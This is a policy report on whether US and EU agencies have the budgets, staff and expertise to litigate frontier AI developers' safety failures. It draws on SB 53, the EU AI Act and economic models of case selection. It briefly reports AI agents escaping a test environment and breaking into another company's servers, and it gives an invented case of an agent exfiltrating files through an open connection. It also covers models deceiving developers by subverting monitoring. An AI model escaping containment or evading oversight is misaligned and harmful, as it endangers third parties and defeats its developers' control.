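# Can regulators litigate frontier AI developers' safety failures? Budgets, staff and technical expertise

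## What a public case against a frontier developer requires

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Public agencies in the United States and the European Union can investigate, sue or fine these companies over a safety failure, meaning a failure to assess, contain, monitor or disclose a serious danger from their own models, whether in a released product or an internal test. Several of these powers are new. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models only since August of that year. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) escaped a test environment and broke into the servers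 of another company, Hugging Face.

A public case against a frontier developer takes lawyers, engineers, money and evidence. The developer has plenty of lawyers, engineers and money, and starts out with nearly all the evidence. Whether an agency can keep up depends heavily on what the law requires it to prove, which varies considerably by legal route. Some routes go through a court from the start, while on others the agency decides and a court reviews its decision afterwards. This report counts both as litigation because the agency's technical claims must withstand a judge's scrutiny either way.

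### The agencies and what each must prove

Every US state has an attorney general (AG), a chief law officer who can sue companies on the public's behalf. The nearest federal counterpart is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. The EU's executive, the European Commission, acts through its AI Office. National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but only the Commission supervises and enforces the rules on general-purpose models, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

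SB 53 is the American statute written most directly for these companies. As reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties and the penalties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days.

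The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation on four grounds:

- the developer failed to publish or send a required document;
- it made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about its compliance with its framework;
- it failed to report a critical safety incident;
- it broke its own framework.

Only the attorney general can recover penalties under SB 53, and private parties cannot sue over noncompliance, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) points out. Violations will therefore go unpenalized if the attorney general's office cannot bring a case.

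The four grounds vary widely in how hard they are to prove. A lawyer can show that a document is missing by checking the developer's website. How hard it is to prove a breach of the framework depends on how the developer worded it. An investigator can check a promise that test machines have no outbound network connection, but if the developer promised "appropriate" isolation, the two sides could argue at length about what was appropriate. A false-statement claim fails if the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so the state may need to show what the company's staff knew when they published it.

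The incident-reporting ground is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury, but only if the model was subverting the developer's controls or monitoring, no test was designed to elicit the behaviour, and the episode "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An agent that breaks into another company's servers and injures nobody may therefore fall outside the reporting duty. To show that the duty applies, a regulator would have to prove a claim about how dangerous the model is, which lawyers cannot do from the paperwork alone.

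SB 53 leaves other state law intact, and that law reaches further. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares. California pleaded both against OpenAI, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, restitution, surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That figure is far below SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. Ten would come to $25,000 and a hundred thousand to $250 million. The two claims also require different evidence. A misleading safety promise can support a UCL claim much as it would support one under SB 53. A nuisance claim doesn't require a promise, but the state has to show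 that the testing endangered a considerable number of people and that the danger outweighed the testing's social value, which involves detailed technical questions.

Other attorneys general have broadly similar consumer-protection statutes. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harms they attribute to ChatGPT, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI statute that takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53. One difference was that the RAISE Act gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives 15 days, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) made that comparison before New York's governor had acted on the bill. Illinois legislators took up the same subject in SB 315.

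The FTC relies on a much older provision, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, it must show a claim or omission that would mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits elsewhere. A first breach of Section 5 does not ordinarily carry a civil penalty. The FTC usually seeks an order, which it can enforce with penalties if the company breaks it.

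In Europe, by contrast, the AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", its category for the most capable ones. These providers must assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). Four further articles, which the European Commission publishes in consolidated form, give the AI Office its enforcement powers.

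Under Article 91 the Commission can send a request for information (RFI), a formal demand for documents or answers. If the answers are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, using outside experts if it wishes. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to comply with certain duties, to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can demand mitigation only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, which makes technical work a legal precondition for that measure. Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

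*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) estimates that a 3% fine would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The same 3% cap applies to a provider that ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly or refuses access to its model. Christoph gives a 1% cap for these failures, but Article 101 contains no such cap. The higher cap matters to an agency short of engineers, because obstruction is far easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment.

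Providers of models that reached the market before August 2025, however, generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Act also excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Yet the duty to assess systemic risks extends to risks that stem from a model's development, so it is unclear whether the Act covers a safety failure during the testing of an unreleased model. The Commission would probably have to connect such a failure to a model already on the market, or to the provider's wider handling of risk, before reaching the merits.

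### Four stages, four different bills

A public case has four stages: investigating, filing, proving the claims and supervising the remedy. An agency can be well equipped for one stage but badly equipped for the next.

Regulators first need a reason to investigate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The criticism is fair but incomplete, because the state also receives incident reports and risk summaries, and the law protects employees who take evidence of violations to the attorney general. Developers may redact parts of what they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can demand it.

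Regulators usually make that demand through an investigative subpoena, a legally enforceable order to hand over documents or testify before any lawsuit exists. Drafting a good one takes some engineering knowledge. Demanding everything about safety testing can produce millions of pages, while demanding the network rules on a particular group of machines in a particular week may produce the evidence needed. Only someone who knows how companies run such tests would think to ask for those rules, or know which logs the company deletes after a few weeks. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for this sort of work. The money at this stage goes on salaries, secure storage and document-review software.

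According to European Commission guidance, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and use its formal powers only if those dialogues fall short. The regulator still needs people who can tell a good answer from an evasive one during these dialogues.

Filing is the cheapest stage. Lawyers do most of the work, choosing the claims, the defendants and the court, and writing the complaint. They need little technical help, but the technical details must be right, because the developer's engineers will read every sentence and its lawyers will use any error to attack the rest. The choice of claims also determines later costs, since each additional theory of wrongdoing adds its own facts to prove.

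Most of the money goes on proving the case. In a US suit, each side must give the other relevant evidence, a process called discovery. Lawyers question witnesses under oath, argue over trade secrets and fight motions to dismiss. Expert witnesses, who explain technical evidence to the court, write reports and are cross-examined on them. California's Department of Justice, the attorney general's department, estimated that its work under SB 53 would require staff including attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, as well as external consultants, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Some of the lawyers may have to defend the statute itself. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and a December 2025 executive order directed the Trump administration to work towards a single national AI policy. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California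 AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the threat this poses to the law.

After a court orders a developer to isolate its tests properly, or the developer promises to do so in a settlement, the agency has to check that it complies. Developers change their models and test systems every few months, so an order that describes today's equipment may no longer fit the systems in use two years later. The agency therefore needs engineers who can inspect the current system and lawyers who can return to court if it falls short. Settling early spares the agency a trial but does not shorten supervision, which may then start when the agency knows less about the system.

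### Who decides

In a US lawsuit, the agency must persuade a judge or a jury, depending on the claim, that its account is more likely true than not. Neither is likely to know much about machine learning, so the agency's specialists must be right and also be able to explain the technical evidence clearly while opposing lawyers try to discredit them. The FTC can instead bring an administrative case before its own judge, with the commissioners deciding on appeal, but a company that loses can still challenge the order in federal court.

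The European Commission both investigates the provider and makes the first decision, following the procedure in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Before deciding, it sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence annexes. The provider can see the documents behind the findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal documents and confidential exchanges between authorities, but they must not share it with the provider. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes.

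The Commission has much stronger powers to obtain evidence than an American agency. The regulation lets it ask for the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine the model's behaviour), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, with as much access as the provider gives its own employees. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market on a *prima facie* finding, before opening formal proceedings. An American attorney general can seek similar access by subpoena or in discovery, but has no comparable procedure set out in advance and should expect to argue over each item before a judge.

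The drawback of the European arrangement is that the Commission has to do the technical work early. A US agency can file with a thin technical account and build the rest with hired experts during discovery. The Commission has to put its reasoning into the decision, where the provider's engineers and later the EU judges will look for mistakes. It does have time to prepare, because it can fine a provider up to five years after the conduct ended, and each investigative step restarts that five-year period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

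### What technical capacity consists of

Technical capacity is an agency's ability to obtain, understand and prove technical facts. It depends on staff, money, access to evidence and expert witnesses, and having more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another.

A regulator needs permanent staff who can read a system log, question an engineer and notice when an answer makes no sense. It also needs money that lasts as long as the case, which annual budgets do not guarantee. It needs access to documents, logs and models, which means both the legal right to see them and the practical means to use that right. The Commission's right to a model's weights is of little use without secure computers to run them on and people to design the tests. Even a well-staffed agency needs outside expert witnesses, because a court gives more weight to a specialist who does not work for one of the parties.

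Independent specialists are hard to find because much of the relevant experience is inside the companies. When the Commission appoints an outside evaluator, it must consider any contract that person has had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it shrinks a pool of candidates that Christoph already considers small.

An invented example shows where the agency could not do without the specialists. Suppose a developer promises in its published safety framework to test agents with advanced hacking skills only on isolated machines, but someone leaves open a connection through which the machines download software. During a test, an agent uses that connection to reach the internet and copies files from a university's server. The agency might have to establish any of the following.

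| Fact to prove | Main evidence | Who can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer promised isolated testing | The published framework | A lawyer |
| Managers knew about the open connection before the test | Emails, engineering tickets, minutes | A lawyer, with some help in reading the tickets |
| The test machines could reach the internet | Network settings, firewall logs | A security specialist |
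| The agent took the files, rather than an employee or an outside hacker | The agent's transcripts, matched against server logs | Security and machine-learning specialists together |
| A careful developer would have closed the connection | Industry practice, the cost of safer designs | A security specialist, as expert witness |
| The agent would do it again, or could do much worse | Repeated tests on the model | A machine-learning specialist with access to the model |

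To show that the developer broke its framework, a regulator must prove the promise and the open connection. A false-statement claim requires proof of the same two facts and, if the developer pleads good faith, evidence of what its managers knew. If the company has published its own account of the incident and conceded that the connection existed, a lawyer can prove most of this from documents. Companies sometimes publish such accounts, which are very useful to an agency with few engineers.

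A nuisance claim is much harder to prove. The state has to show how much danger the testing created and for whom, and the company will answer that the agent touched one server, did little damage and now has better controls. To rebut that, the state needs someone who can run the model and explain the results. A fine under Article 101 for poor risk management falls between the two in difficulty, because the Commission must show at least negligence, which means establishing what a careful provider would have done.

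The hardest technical question is how to define the remedy. If a court orders the developer to keep its promise of isolation, someone has to define isolation for a system that needs to download software to work. An agency without its own specialists could win its case over the broken promise and then have to rely on the developer's engineers to tell the court what a fix would require.

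## How a limited budget decides which cases an agency brings

Between 1968 and 1972, economists worked out much of the theory of how an agency chooses among cases when it can't afford to bring them all. William Landes asked how a prosecutor should divide a fixed budget, Richard Posner extended the question to agencies such as the FTC, and Gary Becker asked how enforcement deters offences. If they are right, even a competent and determined agency may spend most of its money on minor cases.

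### Dividing the money

Landes (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of the Courts*, an essay that first appeared in 1971, describes a prosecutor who wants the largest possible total of expected sentences:

P1 × S1 + P2 × S2 + … + Pn × Sn, where R1 + R2 + … + Rn = B

Here n is the number of defendants, P the chance of convicting each one, S the sentence on conviction, R the money the prosecutor spends on each case, and B the budget. More money raises P, but usually by less with each extra dollar. The prosecutor therefore gets the most from the budget when the last dollar spent on each case adds the same amount to the expected sentence. If another $1,000 would add a month to the expected sentence in one case and a week in another, he should move money to the first. If P stays low no matter how much he spends, he drops the charges.

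The defendant's spending lowers P. Posner (1972), in *The Behavior of Administrative Agencies*, used a simple formula for this contest:

p = e × c / (c + c′)

The agency's chance of winning is p, its spending is c and the defendant's spending is c′. The term e measures how effective the agency's spending is, and is above 1 if, for example, the law is settled in the agency's favour. When e is 1, the agency has a 50% chance of winning if both sides spend the same amount. If the defendant spends four times as much as the agency, that chance falls to 20%.

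Posner's agency has two types of case, and chooses its spending on each to maximise

a × p1 × s1 + b × p2 × s2, where a × c1 + b × c2 = B

There are a cases of the first type and b of the second, s is the public benefit of winning one, and B is again the budget. The defendant has no fixed budget. It keeps hiring lawyers until another dollar saves less than a dollar of expected loss, which happens when

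c′ = √(c × s′ × e′) − c

where s′ is what the defendant stands to lose and e′ is how effective it believes its own money to be. Putting this back into the first formula gives p = e × √(c / (s′ × e′)). The agency must therefore quadruple its spending to double its chance of winning. If the defendant's stakes quadruple and the agency's spending doesn't change, the chance halves.

Extra spending by the agency can also make the defendant spend more. In Posner's model, this happens when the defendant's stake (s′) multiplied by e′ exceeds four times the agency's spending. Below that threshold, the defendant spends less as the agency spends more. If the agency spends $8 million and e′ is 1, the threshold is a stake of $32 million. A frontier developer facing a recall or an order to rebuild its test systems could easily have more than that to lose.

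Posner illustrates the result with a budget of $50, twenty small cases worth $10 each to the public and five large ones worth $40 each, so each group is worth $200. He assumes that the agency's spending is more effective in small cases, where the law tends to be settled (e is 2, compared with 1.5 in large cases). The agency does best by spending $1.66 on each small case and $3.36 on each large one, so two-thirds of the budget goes to small cases. It expects to win 87% of the small cases and 43% of the large ones, where defendants outspend it by about two and a half to one.

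The numbers are arbitrary, and the result favors small cases because of the assumptions. When Posner sets every e and e′ to 1 and gives each defendant the same stakes as the agency, the agency splits its money evenly between large and small cases. If he then doubles what the large defendants stand to lose and changes nothing else, the agency moves a third of its large-case money to small cases. Winning a large case would benefit the public as much as before, but it now costs more. An agency that regulates very rich companies should expect the same pressure to favor smaller cases.

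Posner thought the FTC of his day fitted the pattern. It spent more than five times as much on the average antitrust case as on the average textile or fur labelling case. But the labelling cases, which needed little evidence, still took a large share of its money relative to their importance.

### Settling

A trial usually costs a prosecutor more than a settlement, and the money saved can go to other cases. In Landes's model, the prosecutor will therefore accept any sentence above P × S − d, where P × S is the expected sentence at trial and d is a discount that grows with the saving. The defendant also saves by settling, so both sides would usually accept a range of terms, and their bargaining strength determines where in that range they settle. An agency that badly needs its lawyers elsewhere has a large d, and a defendant who knows this can hold out for gentler terms.

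Posner found that a trial becomes more likely the more the two sides disagree about the agency's chance of winning. In his numerical example, the large cases settle, but the small ones go to trial because the agency puts its chance at 87% and the defendants put it at 51%. Nobody has much basis for predicting how a judge will interpret a new AI statute, so the first cases under SB 53 could be harder to settle than we would expect from their cost.

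Settling also has a drawback that the formulas leave out. PYMNTS reported that Joshua Wright, later an FTC commissioner, and the federal judge Douglas Ginsburg argued that the FTC relied too heavily on consent decrees (settlements with the force of an order). They thought this could lead to sloppy or incomplete investigations, and wanted the agency to handle cases as if they were going to trial.

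### Deterrence as probability times penalty

Agencies bring cases partly to influence companies they never sue. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay from 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do. He writes the number of offences as O = O(p, f, u), where p is the probability that an offence ends in conviction, f is the penalty and u stands for everything else, such as income from lawful work. Raising p or f reduces O. Society's total loss, L, is

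L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

D is the net harm from offences, and C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the social cost of punishment, where b is about zero for fines, which only transfer money, and above 1 for prison.

If offenders are neutral about risk, deterrence depends only on p × f, the probability of conviction times the fine. A 1% chance of a $100 million fine then deters as well as a 10% chance of a $10 million fine, and costs the state much less because it needs far fewer convictions. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy for such offenders is a very low p and a very high f. But most real offenders seemed to him to respond more to the probability than to the penalty, which in his model means they like risk, and a very low p works less well on them.

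Because statutes cap penalties, an agency that can afford to bring only one case in ten may not be able to compensate by seeking ten times the penalty. Suppose a developer saves $5 million by skimping on the isolation of its test machines and has a 10% chance of being penalized. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the saving. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, the state would have to prove more than fifty violations.

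A higher penalty also gives the defendant more reason to fight. If the defendant stands to lose only the penalty, the expected penalty under Posner's formula is p × s′ = e × √(c × s′ / e′). Quadrupling the penalty then only doubles the expected penalty, unless the agency also spends more.

Becker's p is the probability that an offender loses in court, counting offences the agency never notices or decides not to pursue, while Posner's p is the probability that the agency wins a case it has brought. If an agency sues one offender in twenty and wins 80% of its cases, an offender has a 4% chance of losing in court, and that is the figure a company should consider when deciding whether to take a risk.

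### An invented example

Suppose an agency has $2 million a year, or $8 million over four years. It can spend the money on simple deception cases, in which a company's public promise contradicts its own documents. Each costs $500,000, so the agency can bring sixteen in four years, and it wins 80% of them. A win brings a $1 million penalty and prevents $500,000 of harm by deterring other companies.

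Alternatively, the agency can spend all $8 million on one technical case about whether a developer tested a dangerous model safely. A win would bring a $20 million penalty and prevent $30 million of harm elsewhere. The developer stands to lose $200 million in all, mostly from having to change how it works. Under Posner's formula, with e′ at 1, the developer would spend $32 million on its defence. With e at 1.5, the agency has a 30% chance of winning.

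If the agency counts penalties and prevented harm equally, the simple cases are worth 16 × 0.8 × $1.5 million, or $19.2 million. The technical case is worth 0.3 × $50 million, or $15 million, so the agency should bring the simple ones. The table shows how much each assumption would have to change, with the others held constant, for the technical case to be worth more.

| Assumption | Starting value | The technical case is better if it is |
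|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning the technical case | 30% | above 38.4% |
| Penalty in the technical case | $20 million | above $34 million |
| Harm that a technical win prevents | $30 million | above $44 million |
| Chance of winning each simple case | 80% | below 62.5% |
| Simple cases available over four years | 16 | 12 or fewer |

The developer would spend more as the penalty rose, so the penalty threshold should be slightly higher, at about $37 million. The developer's other stakes matter more than this correction. If the agency asked for changes that raised the developer's total exposure to $400 million, the developer would spend about $49 million and the agency's chance of winning would fall to 21%. A win would then have to be worth about $90 million to justify the case, up from $64 million.

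The last row matters because the few frontier developers may not commit sixteen simple violations in four years. But an attorney general can fill the docket with cases against fraudulent lenders and careless data brokers, so a technical AI case competes with every other consumer case in the state.

The choice also depends on whether the agency counts fines as a benefit. Becker treats a fine as a transfer, so only the prevented harm counts. By that measure the simple cases are worth $6.4 million and the technical case $9 million, so the agency should bring the technical case. An agency whose legislature judges it by the money it collects has a reason to choose differently.

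Suppose the agency files the technical case anyway, and after two years the developer offers cash. Settling would free the agency's remaining $4 million for eight simple cases worth $9.6 million. Continuing is worth $15 million to the agency, so it gains from any settlement above $5.4 million, if negotiating costs nothing. The developer puts the agency's chance of winning at 20% and has $16 million of legal costs ahead, so it would pay up to $56 million. Public agencies publish their budgets, so the developer's lawyers can make the same calculation and would open with an offer near the bottom of the range. A cash settlement also would not change the developer's testing.

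### Who chooses inside the agency

The models treat an agency as a single decision-maker, but Robert Katzmann's *Regulatory Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of antitrust work at the FTC, found that the agency's lawyers and economists disagreed about which cases to bring. The lawyers leaned towards prosecution because their careers appeared to depend on trial experience. The economists were cautious about suing at all because they believed that their professional standing depended on opposing unwarranted interference in markets. When the agency did sue, they preferred cases against the structure of a whole industry to cases about one company's conduct. Pitofsky reviewed the book in *Agency Structure, Case Selection, and Public Policy* (1981), while he was an FTC commissioner. He agreed that the two groups differed in this way but doubted Katzmann's explanation, since many economists left for consulting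 firms that valued litigation experience.

In the 1950s and early 1960s the FTC mostly reacted to letters of complaint, many of which congressmen had forwarded. In a busy year it brought more than a hundred modest cases over price discrimination and restrictive dealing, and it rarely challenged a monopoly directly. Pitofsky says these cases brought quick, visible results and spared the agency exhausting fights with giant corporations, which is close to Posner's account. But money was only part of the explanation, because he also says the agency thought Congress wanted such cases and for years believed it had no power to break up a monopoly.

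From the late 1960s, new leaders looked for larger targets, and the antitrust budget doubled and then tripled. Katzmann reported that one case, against the major oil companies, took 12% to 14% of that budget every year for almost a decade and was still in early discovery. Of the 170 antitrust lawyers at the agency in 1975, only 20 had been there before 1970. A lawyer who expects to leave within a few years has little reason to want a case that will continue after they leave, even if it is the best use of the agency's money.

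### When the hard case is worth bringing

An agency may want a precedent more than a penalty. A favourable ruling makes the next similar case easier to win and serves as a warning to other companies. Posner expected agencies to look for cases that matter as precedent but involve little money, because the usual defendant cares only about what it stands to lose in that case. He made an exception for defendants who expect to face the agency again, as frontier developers likely will. A developer may fight a $1 million claim as if it were worth far more, because the ruling will apply to its later incidents, so even a small first case under a new statute could be expensive for the agency.

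Agencies also want publicity, which Landes accounts for by multiplying the value of a conviction at trial by (1 + j), where j grows with the publicity. In the invented example, a j of 0.28 is enough to make the technical case the better choice. An agency's record can also affect its budget. Posner expected the budget to rise with the agency's workload and to fall if its success rate dropped. An agency that worries about its success rate will be tempted to avoid the hard case. *Convictions versus Conviction Rates*, a later model of prosecutors, starts from the fact that prosecutors can achieve a high conviction rate by bringing only their strongest cases.

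Several agencies can share a case, as states often do. If four states split the cost of the hypothetical technical case, each pays $2 million and still has enough for twelve simple cases. They divide the penalty, but all of them benefit from the deterrent effect. If each state counts that effect in full, sharing is worth $24.9 million to it, compared with $19.2 million for bringing only simple cases. The weakness of sharing is that a state does even better if it stays out while the others pay. An agency can also hire private lawyers who take their fee from any money recovered.

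A hard case costs much less if the developer has already published the facts. Suppose the developer's own incident report lets the agency halve its spending on the technical case to $4 million and doubles e to 3. The chance of winning that case rises to 42%, and the other $4 million pays for eight simple cases. Together, the nine cases are worth about $31 million, far more than the sixteen simple cases.

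In-house engineers could have a similar effect, depending on who pays for them. If they raise e from 1.5 to 2 and someone else pays, the technical case is worth $20 million and becomes the better choice. If their $1 million cost comes out of the same $8 million, the case is worth $18.7 million, slightly too little to be the better choice. They would then pay for themselves only if they also helped with other cases. An agency that brings no technical cases has little reason to hire engineers, but without them technical cases seem a poor use of its budget.

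All of this depends on quantities that nobody has measured for frontier AI, especially e and the harm that a win prevents. Court records are a poor guide because they leave out the cases an agency considered and dropped. A 90% success rate could reflect a strong agency, or one so short of staff that it files only cases it is almost certain to win. A long run of small cases could result from a tight budget, a legislature that wanted small cases, or the fact that most violations were small. To separate these explanations, researchers need to study agencies whose budget or workload changed for reasons unrelated to the cases in front of them.

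## Statistical studies of agencies short of money and staff

Nobody appears to have published a statistical study of how money or staff affects an AI regulator's work. The best substitutes are studies of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the honesty of companies' financial reports. The SEC has brought enough cases for researchers to compare its busy offices with its quiet ones. When a company restates its accounts, meaning that it publicly corrects figures it has already published, the SEC has an obvious reason to investigate, and researchers can see whether it did.

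A shortage of money or staff could change how many cases an agency brings, which kinds it chooses and how companies behave. The evidence is weakest on company behaviour, even though the purpose of enforcement is to change it.

### How many cases

SEC investigations are confidential, so outsiders could not tell how busy an office was until researchers obtained the opening and closing dates of past investigations through freedom-of-information requests. Bonsall, Holzman and Miller (2024), in *Wearing out the Watchdog*, used such dates to count each office's open investigations at a given time, and asked whether offices with a larger backlog were less likely to investigate a new restatement.

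*The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations* (2021), a summary by the same three researchers on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that a backlog one standard deviation above the mean reduced the likelihood of an investigation by 10.4% in relative terms. Once an office had opened an investigation, the same increase in backlog reduced the likelihood of an enforcement action by 19.4%, and investigations took longer. If both reductions apply to one office, the same set of restatements would lead to about 28% fewer enforcement actions.

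The main threat to this inference is that the backlogs weren't randomly assigned. An office with several complicated frauds closes cases slowly, so a large backlog may reflect hard cases as well as too few investigators. An office may also be busy because a local industry is in trouble, and restatements at such times may differ from those in quieter years. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if, as the researchers suggest, offices can't hire investigators quickly when work piles up.

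Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014), in *Public Enforcement of Securities Market Rules*, studied the SEC's budget and enforcement actions from shortly after the Second World War until 2010. When the budget rose, the agency became more active, but the number of enforcement cases fell. They interpret the fall as better compliance. If they are right, a legislature that judged the SEC by its case count would have missed the benefit of the extra money.

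But that study follows a single agency over time, so anything else that changed along with the budget could explain the result. For example, Kedia and Rajgopal (2011) point out in *Do the SEC’s Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?* that the SEC's budget tends to rise after major accounting frauds come to light. Companies may behave better after such a scandal whether or not the SEC has more money.

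Case numbers also change for reasons unrelated to resources. Blann and White studied SEC regional offices implicated in a scandal within the agency, and found that these offices opened more investigations afterwards and brought more accounting cases. The burst of new investigations was short-lived. Pressure from above is a plausible cause, since SEC leaders could see each office's activity in internal tracking systems and Congress could lean on those leaders, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?*

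An agency's leaders can also reduce enforcement. *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026), by the economic consultancy Brattle, describes a sustained slowdown under the SEC's current leadership. In the six months to March 2026, the agency brought no foreign-bribery cases, and only 22% of its actions, a record low, were against companies or other organizations alone. Someone who looked only at the totals might have attributed the slowdown to the budget.

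### Which cases an overloaded agency drops

Landes and Posner predicted that an agency with a tight budget would move towards cases that are cheap to win. Bonsall and colleagues could test part of this because the SEC had publicly named its priorities, which included improper accounting for revenue, insider trading and large losses to shareholders. Busy offices did not appear to neglect restatements that involved revenue, or those in which executives had sold a lot of stock while the figures were wrong. But they were less likely to investigate the restatements that cost shareholders the most. Such investigations take longer, so they use more of a busy office's resources.

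In their 2019 draft, Bonsall, Holzman and Miller found that busy offices also avoided complex restatements, larger companies and companies they knew less about. In the later version, busy offices were less likely to investigate companies that had recently lobbied the federal government, though company size may partly explain this, since large companies lobby more. When a busy office brought an enforcement action, it obtained smaller penalties and required fewer changes to how the company was governed.

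*The road not taken*, a study of why the SEC leaves some misreporting to private lawsuits, is more reassuring, because it suggests that an overloaded agency drops its marginal cases and keeps the serious ones. It covers 354 company-years of misreporting from 1995 to 2011 that the SEC investigated and that also, as far as the author could tell, led to a class-action settlement. The SEC was more likely to take no action, rather than sanction the company, when its backlog was larger. But it was less likely to drop a case if the misreporting was large or lasted a long time, especially when the backlog was large.

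Both results could be right, because Bonsall and colleagues show which investigations a busy office opens, while *The road not taken* concerns investigations already under way. An office might turn away large, difficult cases at the start and still pursue the worst of those it accepted. *The road not taken* also takes the dates of misreporting from different sources, using the SEC's own documents for companies the SEC sanctioned and the class actions for the others. If the SEC investigates more thoroughly than private lawyers do, the sanctioned cases will look worse partly because the SEC pursued them. The size of the misreporting also explains only about 5% of the variation in whether the SEC acted.

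The effect of constraints also seems to depend on what prompts an investigation. *When are firms on the hot seat?* finds that constraints on the SEC changed how strongly signs of noncompliance and private-sector scrutiny predicted an investigation, but not how strongly public triggers did. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that backlogs lead offices to pass over restatements, which are public. The studies may count different events as public triggers.

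Public attention can also pull staff away from better cases. In the 2000s, journalists reported that many American companies had backdated their executives' stock options, picking an earlier day with a lower share price so that the options were worth more. The SEC responded with investigations, 160 of which were open at the peak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stock Options*. By November 2007, about 80 remained open, and the agency had brought civil actions against seven companies and 26 former executives. Meanwhile, the number of investigative attorneys in its enforcement division fell 11.5% between fiscal years 2004 and 2008, according to GAO (2009), Congress's audit office.

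Choi, Wiechman and Pritchard (2013), in *Scandal Enforcement at the SEC*, found that the agency's investigations shifted significantly towards backdating and away from other accounting problems. Later backdating investigations were more likely than early ones to end without a monetary penalty, and less likely to target individuals or to run alongside a criminal investigation. Share prices also fell less when companies disclosed the later investigations, and the accounting errors became smaller relative to those in the SEC's other cases.

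Choi and colleagues concede that they cannot directly test whether the SEC gave up more important cases to pursue backdating cases, though they think the evidence strongly suggests it. Ribstein (2011), in *Illinois Corporate Colloquium*, accepted that the agency had neglected other accounting cases but was less sure that the backdating cases had become weaker. Investors may already have worked out which companies were involved, or decided that backdating mattered little, before the later investigations became public. Any sensible agency also starts with the worst offenders, so later cases should be weaker even if it has plenty of money.

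Kedia and Rajgopal also found that the SEC was more likely to act when a restatement attracted more news coverage. Adding coverage to their statistical model raised its explanatory power, on a rough measure, from 20% to 33%. Coverage may save investigators work by uncovering evidence, or make inaction embarrassing for the SEC. Worse frauds may also attract both more coverage and more SEC action.

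One study used distance from an SEC office to represent the cost of an investigation, because SEC officials had described travel as a significant drain on resources. Among companies that had restated their income downwards, the SEC was more likely to act against those in counties within 100 km of one of its offices, but only by 3.8% in relative terms. Even this difference may not come from travel costs, since SEC staff also hear more about companies nearby.

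### How companies respond

Kedia and Rajgopal mainly examined whether companies misreport less when the SEC is close. They identified 331 companies that corrected their income downwards between January 1997 and June 2002. They then compared each county's share of these companies with its share of all public companies, across 985 counties with at least one corporate headquarters. Counties within 100 km of an SEC office had about 0.1 fewer of the correcting companies than their other characteristics would predict.

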